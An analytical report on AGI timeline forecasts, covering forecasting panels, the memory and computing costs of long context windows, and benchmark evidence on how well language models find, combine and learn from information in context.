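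These figures make a 40-year wait for widespread use look unlikely. They are weaker evidence about the reorganisation of work, because a bank can buy a coding tool for every developer without reorganising. Narayanan says this last stage has hardly begun even in software, which adopted AI early. Revenue of $10 billion was also only 0.05% of Erdil's $20 trillion, so to reach that figure, growth would have to stay fast for a long time after the easiest customers had signed up.

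Patel's comparison with new hires also counts against the analogy with electricity. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, but a company could take on a sufficiently capable AI agent much as it takes on an employee. The speed of adoption therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes, which the two sides dispute.

### Panels, surveys and prediction platforms

Forecasts from groups outside the labs range from 2028 to 2050.

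| Group | Answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
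| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The institute's panel has more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Metaculus is open to anyone, and its forecasters are probably more interested in AI than most people. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, also published results in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024, so they hadn't seen the following 21 months of progress.

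**The definition** used can move a forecast by years. In the same month, Metaculus forecasters gave dates four years apart for the site's two questions. Its question on "human-machine intelligence parity" covers only exam questions in maths, physics and computer science, and in 2025 its forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that exam results don't show whether AI can replace professionals. Erdil's dates also vary with the definition. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median in early 2025 for US economic growth above 5% was 2055 to 2060, which is 10 to 15 years later than his date for remote work.

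The institute's panel looks closer to the labs than it is because the experts' 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. With the 20% included, the overall chance reaches 50% when this conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which puts the overall median at roughly 2057.

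A forecast's date matters because almost all forecasters have been shortening their timelines. 80,000 Hours found this in all five groups of forecasters it reviewed, though it considered none of them especially reliable. In a 2022 tournament that closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. Superforecasters' 2026 forecasts imply a chance of at least 40% by the same year, though under a different definition.

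The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of people who took part in both its first and eighth rounds. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely turn out to be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Because these were the same people, a change in who took part can't explain the shift.

Other wording choices can also affect the results. A critic in the discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argued that this panel's answers to an earlier question were hard to interpret because its baseline scenario was more optimistic than most forecasts. The AGI question avoids that problem by asking directly for probabilities and dates.

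Even after these adjustments, a large disagreement remains. Amodei gives a 90% chance of a country of geniuses by 2036, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 of AI that beats strong professionals. Different definitions alone are unlikely to explain this gap, because millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates would probably lead within three years to a product that outperforms good accountants at up to five times their cost. Slow adoption could account for some of the delay, but the panel must also doubt that such systems will exist by then.

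## What longer context costs in memory and computing

Erdil expects long context to make AI slower and more expensive, but Amodei thinks ordinary engineering can bring the cost down. "This isn't a research problem," he told Patel in February 2026. "This is an engineering and inference problem." Inference means running a model after training. He also admitted that he no longer follows the technical details. Outsiders can check much of the claim with arithmetic, because the memory and computing a model needs depend on how it uses its context.

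### How attention works

Language models use their context through a procedure called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help at this point in the text, the key describes what kind of information the token provides, and the value is that information.

Suppose the text so far is "Priya sent the invoice because she", and the model is processing "she".

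1. It multiplies the query for "she" by the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a score.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. With only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 67%, 24% and 9%.
3. It adds up the values in those proportions. If "Priya" has most of the weight, the result consists mostly of information about Priya.

The model repeats this in each of its layers, which process the text one after another. Each layer also runs several versions of it at once, called heads, which can pick up different relationships between words.

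The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of computing them again. The cache saves a great deal of computing, but it takes up memory for as long as the conversation is active.

### The memory for one conversation

The size of an ordinary cache follows from the model's design:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

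The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value, each a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose design is public, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and it normally uses two bytes per number. Its cache therefore takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the cache is roughly 80,000 times the size of the text it represents.

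At 1 million tokens, the cache would take up 328 GB, more than twice as much as the model's 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB. At 100 million tokens, the top of the range Patel suggested for six months of learning on the job, the cache would take up 33 TB. All the model's users can share the weights, but every conversation needs its own cache.

Llama is only an illustration. Its context window is about 130,000 tokens, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the equivalent figures for their models. But its layout isn't unusual. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls 8 key-value heads with a dimension of 128 "one of the common configurations" and uses it as a baseline.

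### The computing for each new token

The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the context. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads, which share the 8 sets of keys and values. For each earlier token, attention takes about 4 × 80 × 64 × 128 operations, or 2.6 million. The 4 covers one multiplication and one addition for each number in the key and in the value. The rest of the model takes about two operations per weight for each new token, or 140 billion, however long the context is.

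Attention therefore takes as much computation as all the other work combined at a context of about 53,000 tokens. It takes about 19 times as much as the other work at 1 million tokens, and about 1,900 times as much at 100 million.

Those figures are for writing one more token at the end of a long context. Reading the whole context takes more computing in total, because the model has to process every token, and each one has more tokens before it than the last. For this model, reading a text of 10 million tokens would take about 91 times as much computing as reading one of 1 million. If companies had to use this design, Amodei's claim would look weak for anything close to months of experience.

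### How much experience fits in the window

Whether a million tokens is a lot depends on what they record. Epoch AI gives two estimates, which differ enormously.

The first estimate assumes that an AI agent records its work as screenshots, at two images a second and 250 tokens each. That is 500 tokens a second, so a million tokens last about half an hour. The second estimate includes only language. A person at work might read 30,000 tokens a day, about the length of three scientific papers, and speak or think in words for six hours, which adds 60,000. Epoch rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day.

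| Tokens | As screenshots | As text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Half an hour | 10 days |
| 10 million | Six hours | Three to four months |
| 35 million | 19 hours | A year |
| 10 billion | Eight months | Nearly 300 years |

Amodei's description of a million tokens as "days of human learning" fits the text estimate, but it is far too generous for screenshots.

Neither estimate is a good guide to a whole job, though. The eight months in the table are months of recording around the clock. At Epoch's rate, six months of work, or 1,040 hours, would take 1.9 billion tokens. Two images a second is also more than needed when someone is reading a page. At one image every ten seconds, a million tokens would cover 11 hours.

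But 250 tokens may be too few to read small print on a busy screen. The design in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) implies about 1,000 tokens for the largest image it supports. At two images a second, that would cut the half hour to eight minutes.

The text estimate is weak for a different reason, which is that two thirds of its tokens represent speech and thought, and nobody writes down an employee's thoughts. Even if a company recorded meetings and saved every message, its AI would still lack much of what Epoch counted.

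### Window sizes from 2020 to 2026

The early figures in the table come from Rickard's *The Context Length Observation*, and those for mid-2023 to mid-2025 come from a list by Epoch AI. Up to April 2025, each row gives a longer context length than the one before. The later rows give the context lengths that leading models offered.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
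| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 1 million |

The two models of November 2026 were among the newest from Anthropic and Google. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the size of Claude's context window. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives the size of Gemini's window, which has to hold both the model's input and its output.

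Epoch estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. It fitted the trend to models whose windows were among the ten longest at release, using data through June 2025.

The trend did not continue. In November 2026 leading models still had windows of 1 million tokens, the same as in June 2025. Growth of 30 times a year would have given them more than 120 million, and even growth at the bottom of the interval would have given them 26 million.

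Much of Epoch's estimate reflects growth in context windows from 32,000 tokens in June 2023 to 2 million less than a year later. Google's longest window then shrank from 2 million tokens for Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025 to 1 million for Gemini 2.5 Pro the following month. Llama 4 Scout is the exception, but aicentral's *The million token models* reports that its recall gets worse beyond a million tokens.

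Context length has grown much more slowly over longer periods. By Rickard's figures, OpenAI's models went from 512 tokens with GPT-1 in 2018 to 128,000 with GPT-4 in 2023, roughly tripling each year. At that rate, leading models would go from 1 million tokens in November 2026 to 21 million, the amount a person could read in six months of full-time work, by about autumn 2029. That is slightly later than Amodei's range of one to three years from February 2026.

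Companies could build longer context windows than the ones they sold. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said in March 2024 that all three Claude 3 models could take in more than a million tokens, but it launched them with 200,000. It didn't offer general customers a million-token window on its Sonnet models until 2025. Epoch reports that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run.

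This supports Amodei's view that the obstacle has been cost. It also counters Patel's objection that context windows had stayed roughly the same size since GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens. Windows grew about eightfold after that and then stopped growing, but at least one company could already have offered longer ones.

Prices suggest that a million-token context window has become cheaper to provide. In March 2026, Willison noted that Google charged extra for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI for GPT-5.4 above 272,000, while Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge. Claude Fable 5.2 also has a single input rate for its whole window, $8 per million tokens. Companies can sell at a loss or a large profit, so prices are only indirect evidence of cost.

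Subquadratic, a small company, may already have gone further with Savant, a model it released in early December. Dotson (2026) describes the model as a cheap way to give agents very long context in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*. SnipVote's *SubQSavant* (2026) lists a context window of 4 million tokens and a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, one eightieth of Anthropic's. AI models write SnipVote's summaries, so both numbers need confirmation.

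### Storing less for each token

Designers can reduce each factor in the cache formula. The best public evidence of how far the memory and computing needed for longer context can fall comes from DeepSeek, which publishes its designs.

Llama's 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Without this sharing, its cache would be eight times larger, at 2.6 MB per token. *UNIQUE* (2026), a paper on attention methods, describes a further step in which the model compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one short list of numbers.

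**Tokens.** The model can merge neighbouring tokens into one entry. In DeepSeek-V4, some layers merge every 4 tokens and others every 128.

**Bytes.** The software can round the stored numbers. Going from 16 bits to about 4 makes the cache nearly four times smaller.

**Layers.** Several layers can use the same stored entries instead of each keeping its own.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, combines all four. Only four of its 40 layers create entries for the whole context, and the others reuse them. Three of those four merge each pair of tokens into one entry, so the model stores two and a half entries per token (3 × ½ + 1), compared with 40 in an ordinary design with the same number of layers. Each entry takes 288 bytes, plus 68 for an index that helps the model find it, for a total of 890 bytes per token.

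| Design | Bytes per token | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 327,680 | 328 GB | 33 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 3,600 | 3.6 GB | 360 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.9 GB | 89 GB |

DeepSeek's models support only 1 million tokens, so the last column is an extrapolation. The figures also leave out a small, fixed amount of memory for the most recent tokens. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash needs 1/437 as much cache per token as its first model, released in November 2023. On average, the cache needed per token fell by a factor of between eight and nine each year.

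The text tokens Epoch estimates for six months of work would take about 16 GB of memory at 890 bytes per token, which is clearly affordable for one employee's work. Six months of screenshots at two a second would take about 1.7 TB, which might be affordable for one highly paid job, but not for millions of agents at once.

An agent also needs its cache again every time it takes another step. DeepSeek keeps caches for at least 72 hours on solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than the memory on AI chips, so the model doesn't have to read the same material twice. If an agent takes 100 steps with a full million-token window in Claude Fable 5.2, and the model reads the whole window each time at $8 per reading, the customer would pay $800. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input it has already stored, which brings the total to about $28, not counting the agent's output.

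Some of these savings involve losing detail. *UNIQUE* points out that merging or deleting tokens is irreversible, so the model can't recover the original detail if it matters later. Patel had this problem when a summary of his session left out the reason for an edit. Merging two tokens probably loses little, but merging 128 could lose a lot. DeepSeek reports that its shortcuts hardly affect the quality of answers, but this is based on its own tests.

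### Reading less of what is stored

Even with a smaller cache, a model may still compare each new token with everything before it. Sparse attention reduces that work. The model first gives every stored entry a rough score, which takes little computation, and then runs full attention only on the highest-scoring entries. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each layer that uses this method reads 512 selected entries, even if the cache contains a million. Unlike deletion, sparse attention keeps the other entries in the cache, so the model can still select them for a later token.

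The first pass still has to scan the whole context. To reduce the computation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does a full scan in the first layer of the second half of the network and keeps up to 16,384 candidates. Later layers search only those candidates or reuse an earlier selection.

At 1 million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computing per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used sparse attention. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much computing and 7% as much cache. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to 1 million raises V4.1-Flash's computing per new token by a quarter, whereas with Llama's design it would rise about 18-fold. DeepSeek counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so some of the savings come from lower-precision arithmetic rather than fewer comparisons.

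The remaining growth would matter at much greater lengths. If it stays proportional to context length, each new token would take about 26 times as much computing with a context of 100 million tokens as with one of 4,000, compared with more than 1,700 times as much for Llama's design.

With linear attention, neither the memory nor the work per token increases with the length of the text, because the model keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it with each new token. But the block can hold only a limited amount, so the details of a long text start to overwrite each other. This makes linear attention a poor fit for a job in which one remark from four months ago may become important, unless the designer combines it with some ordinary attention.

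The evidence on cost mostly favours Amodei. A company could probably afford to serve tens of millions of tokens of text with existing methods. But calling this engineering understates the work, because DeepSeek had to redesign its models and train them from scratch, and much of that would usually count as research. *DeepSeek-V4* describes efficient long context as a foundation for exploring "future paradigms like online learning", which suggests that DeepSeek sees it as a step towards continual learning rather than a substitute for it.

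### Training on long sequences

DeepSeek now trains its models at their full context length, which should help if Amodei is right about why they struggle with long contexts. It trained DeepSeek-V4 first on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally 1 million. V4.1-Flash started at 64,000 and moved to 1 million for the last 11 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens, or about a quarter.

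Patel asked Amodei whether training on longer sequences would mean fewer examples for the same amount of computing, but they moved on without settling it. With Llama's design it would, because training on million-token sequences would take nearly ten times as much computing per token as training on 8,000-token sequences. With sparse attention, the computing per token hardly grows as sequences lengthen to a million tokens.

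Suitable text is harder to find. Epoch estimates that a scientific paper is about 10,000 tokens long, so a million-token sequence could hold a hundred. DeepSeek packs documents together to fill its sequences and prevents the model from attending across the boundaries between them. A million-token sequence made of a hundred papers therefore gives the model no practice at connecting things a million tokens apart. DeepSeek made a particular effort to collect long documents for V4, but it doesn't say how many were close to the full sequence length.

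The shortage of training data gets much worse at 100 million tokens, because few documents are that long. A model would need something like a complete record of a person's work over months or years, in which later events depend on earlier ones. Software projects come closest, with their histories of changes and discussions. For most other jobs, a company would have to record the material first or generate it artificially. Faster chips and smaller caches don't help with this, so the availability of training data is the least supported part of Amodei's claim.

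### Slower experiments

Reinforcement learning adds a delay, because the training program can't score an attempt until the model has finished it. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview quoted by Epoch that experiments are easy to repeat when a model responds instantly and much harder when it takes three hours. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they often need the results of one round to design the next. Brown said this was probably "the strongest case for long timelines".

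A team that waits three hours for each result could in principle complete about 2,900 rounds a year in sequence, but only 12 if each round takes a month. Long tasks also tend to provide less feedback. A research project, for example, might take months to show whether its direction was good.

AI can shorten some of this by working faster than people. At ten times human speed, six months of programming would take about 18 days. But a model can't speed up a client who takes a week to reply or an audience that has yet to watch a video.

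Labs could partly avoid this problem by recording six months of someone's work, loading the whole record into a model's context and testing the model on the following day's tasks. Each test would take hours, and researchers could repeat it with different designs. But the model would be learning from someone else's decisions, and the record can't show how a client would have responded to a different email.

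## How well models use and learn from long context

A model with six months of someone's work in its context still has to use it. If that work is an accountant's correspondence with one client, the model may need to find a fact, such as the invoice number the client gave in March. It may need to combine facts, such as by noticing that a refund in June cancels part of that invoice. Or it may need to learn a skill, such as preparing next year's accounts the way this client likes them, including in situations the letters don't cover.

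By late 2026 the best model could find facts almost perfectly in a million tokens. The evidence that models can combine facts or learn skills from context is much weaker, even when the material is short. Of these three abilities, only learning skills would replace months on the job.

### Finding a fact

In early tests, researchers hid one sentence, called the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* showed that models did best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the context, and worst when it was in the middle. Models soon became good at simple needle tests. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, complained in its 2025 work on "context rot" that their high scores had made long context look like a solved problem.

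A simple needle test is easy partly because the question usually repeats words from the needle. The NoLiMa test removes that clue. For example, if the text says that Marta's office overlooks the Colosseum, the question might be who works in Rome. Chroma reports that scores drop significantly on questions of this kind. Scores also fall with length on AbsenceBench, where the model has to notice that something is missing. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues used RULER, a broader set of tests, and found that most models got worse as the context grew, often well before it reached the advertised limit.

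In 2026, labs often quoted scores on a harder test called MRCR v2. In its eight-needle version, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, such as for a short poem about rain, and the model has to reproduce the answer to the fifth. It must tell nearly identical passages apart and keep track of their order.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
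| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not given | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not given | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

The last two rows come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement. The others come from CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog that credits OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement. OpenAI ran its own models on its own version of the test and reported the best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so an independent rerun would be useful.

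Even so, the change is large. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, got nearly two thirds of the longest cases wrong, and six months later Astra got fewer than 4% wrong. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's long-standing problems. But progress has been uneven across companies. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, more than twice the score of its successor, Opus 4.7. Either Anthropic's newer model got worse at this task or the two tests used different settings.

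These results resolve much of Patel's objection that models get worse as their context fills up, at least for tasks that involve finding something. They also fit Amodei's guess that the decline came from how labs trained the models rather than from a basic limit. But every answer in MRCR appears word for word in the context, which is rarely true of the answers to questions people face at work. MRCR is also the only test listed under "Long Context" in OpenAI's results for Astra.

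### Combining scattered facts

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a test from Tencent and Fudan University, is closer to ordinary work. Its 405 tasks use group chats, personal notes, document histories and activity logs. In one task, the model reads a long, noisy group chat about a book club dinner. The members keep changing the date and the restaurant, and some have conflicting constraints. The model has to work out the final plan, who will probably come and who organised it. In another task, the model compares workout logs from before and after an injury to judge which muscles have not recovered.

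When *CL-bench Life* came out in April, the best of ten leading models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. In group chats, models often confused who was speaking or whom a message was about.

The size of the context window did not cause the failures. The contexts average 19,400 tokens, and a task's length had little to do with whether models solved it. On MRCR, GPT-5.4 scored above 90% both at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens and at 32,000 to 64,000, so it could reliably find information in texts of about this size. The two tests are scored differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 90% and 19%.

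Astra might do far better than the models in the April comparison, all of which are at least two releases behind it or come from other companies. Several tests that looked very hard in March 2026 were also nearly solved by September.

### Kalamang from a grammar book

The best-known demonstration of a model learning a skill from context involves Kalamang, a language with almost no text online. In a test called Machine Translation from One Book, the model reads a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, then translates sentences between Kalamang and English. Sholto Douglas was probably referring to this test when he claimed in 2024 that a model had beaten a human expert at learning an obscure language.

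Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, found problems with that comparison. Each of the original tests had only 50 short, easy sentences. The person who provided the human score wasn't fluent and may have picked up Kalamang from the examples during the test. In Google's version, the same person also rated both the model's translations and their own.

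They then tested which part of the book helped with translation. About 18% of the book's text consists of Kalamang words, phrases and sentences with English translations, and the rest explains the grammar. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the book and scored its translations with chrF++, which measures, from 0 to 100, how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one.

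| Material in the model's context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with each word's parts labelled | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book plus 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples alone did slightly better than the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book beat the plain examples by 3.6 points, but beat the labelled examples by only 0.7. More than 80,000 words of explanation therefore added almost nothing, while 400 more translated sentences added 9 to 12 points.

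The explanations did raise the score by 12 to 15 points when the model was given nothing else. But Aycock and colleagues found that scores closely followed how many of the test's words appeared in the material. The explanations contain many Kalamang words, so they could help the model as a phrasebook would, without teaching it any grammar.

One pair of results fits the vocabulary explanation less neatly. Translations made with the whole book and a word list scored 38.3 into Kalamang and 39.6 into English, while those made with the example sentences and the same list scored 34.7 in both directions. That explanation allows for a difference this large, but the grammar may also have helped.

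The model could use grammar presented in a different form. Aycock and colleagues gave it the examples and a standardised list of Kalamang's grammatical features, such as word order, and asked it to label the parts of words. It got 46.1% right, compared with 40.1% when given the whole book and 21.0% when given only its explanations. With the examples but not the list, it got 45.4%, so the list also added little, only 0.7 percentage points.

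This matters for work because people learn from colleagues and manuals largely through explanations. A manager might tell a new employee never to send a certain client a quote on a Friday, because the client's finance team doesn't review it until Monday and by then has forgotten the context. An employee who understands the reason also knows not to send one the day before a public holiday. A model that learns mainly from examples may handle cases that resemble old ones but fail on the first unusual one.

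But Gemini 1.5 Flash was a cheap 2024 model that answered without the long reasoning later models use. Linguists also write such grammars for other linguists, not for learners. Aycock and colleagues say their results don't show that models can't understand books in general. A model from late 2026 might work through the rules one at a time.

### Invented laws and drone manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of written instructions. Experts prepared 500 contexts containing knowledge that was very unlikely to appear in training data, including the legal system of an invented country, a new programming language and altered scientific definitions. Each context took about 20 hours to prepare. When the team withheld the contexts from one model, that model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, which confirms that the tasks depend on the new material.

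Ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst on tasks that required working out a rule from data instead of applying one stated in the text, solving an average of 11.8%.

In one task, a user wants a drone to deliver hazardous material urgently in gusting wind, and tells the model to call a function that skips the safety checks. The manual in the context contains no such function and requires an airspace request before the flight. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the invented function. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the airspace request, the drone's number and the destination, so it met only two of the four requirements.

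According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. The average task has 16.6 requirements. A model that met each one 92% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25). A model with a low score could therefore have met nearly all the requirements on many of the tasks it failed.

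Other results suggest that it doesn't. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page that collects published scores, lists a system that met 63.4% of the individual requirements and solved 26% of the tasks. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have solved almost no tasks. It must have completed some tasks fully and missed many of the requirements on others.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked about 17,500 of the missing requirements against the task and its context, and traced 95.5% to something there. The text stated 71.6% outright, and only 0.4% could not be derived from it. Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the context and 62% involved misusing it, with many involving both. Stronger models ignored the context less often than weaker ones, but misused it about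 as often.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%. Scores were worse on longer inputs. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs, although the average input was only 10,400 tokens.

The Aggregate Digest (2026) reported on 24 May that GPT-5.4 had taken the lead with 27.9%. That is a modest gain, but it predates Astra. It would also help to know how skilled people score when they read the same documents and have to meet every requirement.

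### Improving from one task to the next

An employee should do the tenth task better than the first because of experience gained in between. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems for this kind of improvement by giving them sequences of related tasks and separating their gains from their initial ability. It contains 301 tasks in six sequences, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. The test is unrelated to Dou and colleagues' similarly named work.

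Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.196, using the simplest method, which was to leave its earlier experience in the context. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and more expensive model, scored 0.183 with the same method. Asawa and colleagues found that this method also beat systems built specifically to manage memory.

This supports both Amodei's view that context is a good way to learn on the job, or at least the best one available, and Patel's view that models don't do it well. The agents often concluded too much from their latest observation, or failed to reuse in one task what they had learned in another. A new employee can make the first mistake by deciding from one angry reply that customers hate email, but a colleague usually corrects them.

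More experience could make some models' work worse. In Vending-Bench, a long simulation, a model tries to make a profit running a vending-machine business through a series of simple tasks. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their context is full. It described a similar problem in everyday use, where a model fixates on earlier mistakes in a long conversation until the user gives up and starts a new one.

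Agents in late 2026 are clearly more coherent than earlier ones, as their longer time horizons show. But a test of separate tasks can't measure whether a model would run a vending machine better in its second year than in its first.

### Notes, summaries and search

Developers can also avoid relying on one very long window. The usual method is compaction, in which the model summarises its work when the window fills and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed, a problem Patel had with Claude Code.

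OpenAI introduced another method with Astra. In Codex, its coding agent, the model can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it never wrote down. OpenAI released this as an experimental option in September and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

This could solve Patel's problem, but only if the model knows when to search. An agent about to reverse an edit has to suspect that somebody had a reason for it. A person who took part in the discussion would often remember the reason without looking it up.

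Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are the strongest evidence that managing context well can greatly improve performance. OpenAI's software let the model keep its internal reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long sessions. Because the model could reuse work it had already done, it scored much higher than it did on the standard software and cost less to run ($19,000 rather than $26,000, according to Willison).

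Recursive Language Models keep the long text outside the model's context. The model writes short programs to search the text, passes pieces to copies of itself and combines their answers. In principle, this lets it work with texts far longer than its context window.

The method has helped less with learning from the text. Wizwand lists several versions tested on CL-bench in May 2026, all using the small model GPT-5 mini. The basic version solved 14% of the tasks. Adding an ordinary search tool left the score at 14%, adding compaction raised it to 20%, and an add-on called PEEK raised it to 26%. All the listed scores are even numbers, which would fit a sample of only 50 tasks. If so, the difference between 14% and 26% is six tasks.

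In a broader comparison, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* tried twelve existing methods on CL-bench and found that they gained little over giving the model the whole text. The drone task suggests why. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the error code related to the airspace rule in its explanation but left out the step that the rule requires, and better search can't help a model that has found the relevant passage but doesn't act on it.

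### Changing the weights

Test-time training changes a model's weights during use, which notes and longer context windows do not. The software trains the model for a few rounds on the material at hand, and the model then answers with the adjusted weights. Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, treats a model as a set of parts that update at different speeds. The fast parts are meant to learn new material while the slow ones protect older skills from catastrophic forgetting.

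In a small experiment with Kalamang, Aycock and colleagues compared the two ways of learning. They put the book's example sentences in the context of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trained its weights on them, or did both.

| How the model received the examples | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| In context | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| In the weights | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| Both | 28.8 | 33.1 |

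Neither updating the weights nor reading the material in context was clearly better, but using both added more than 8 points. The comparison is imperfect because the context-only result comes from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Still, it suggests that the two methods can complement each other.

When Aycock and colleagues trained Gemini on the sentences, it translated 6 to 12 points worse than when it had them in its context. They suspect that its extensive earlier training as an assistant interfered. By contrast, after an hour's training on one chip, a specialised translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It scored about 6 points lower than Gemini translating from Kalamang.

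This is a reason for caution about Ryan Greenblatt's proposal to solve Patel's podcast problem with fine-tuning and some RL. Training worked well on a single-purpose model but badly on a general assistant, the kind of model Patel would need. But this was one experiment on a 2024 model, and it didn't use RL, so it is far from decisive.

Separate weights for each customer would also bring practical problems. An AI company now serves the same weights to everyone and can test them before release. If thousands of customers each had a model that kept changing, the company would have to store every version and check that none had lost abilities or developed unwanted behavior.

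Epoch AI describes two options that avoid this. A model could use its idle time to review and connect recent experiences and write a better context for the next day. Or developers could leave the weights unchanged and train the cache of keys and values that attention reads, so that it holds more than a written summary could. Both would need software that captures people's work and shares it with the model.

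No leading lab appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps changing its weights as it works for a customer. Whether continual learning had arrived by December 2026 depends partly on the definition. Epoch requires only that a model keep acting on new information, and Astra's notes and searchable history meet that standard in a basic way. Patel requires that an assistant get better at a job over months, and Astra's notes don't demonstrate that kind of improvement.

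### The 2023 argument about memory

In a November 2023 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave very different dates for the automation of remote work, partly because they disagreed about whether language models could learn and stay coherent during a long task. Erdil thought the models might become incoherent over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex code, or lack a sense of which research is promising.

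Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that models had these weaknesses because nobody had trained them not to. He agreed with a critic of the dialogue that there would be no AGI without progress on long-term memory and exploratory work. But he already saw significant progress and expected more within one to three years. He said he would admit he had been "totally wrong" if none had come after four years.

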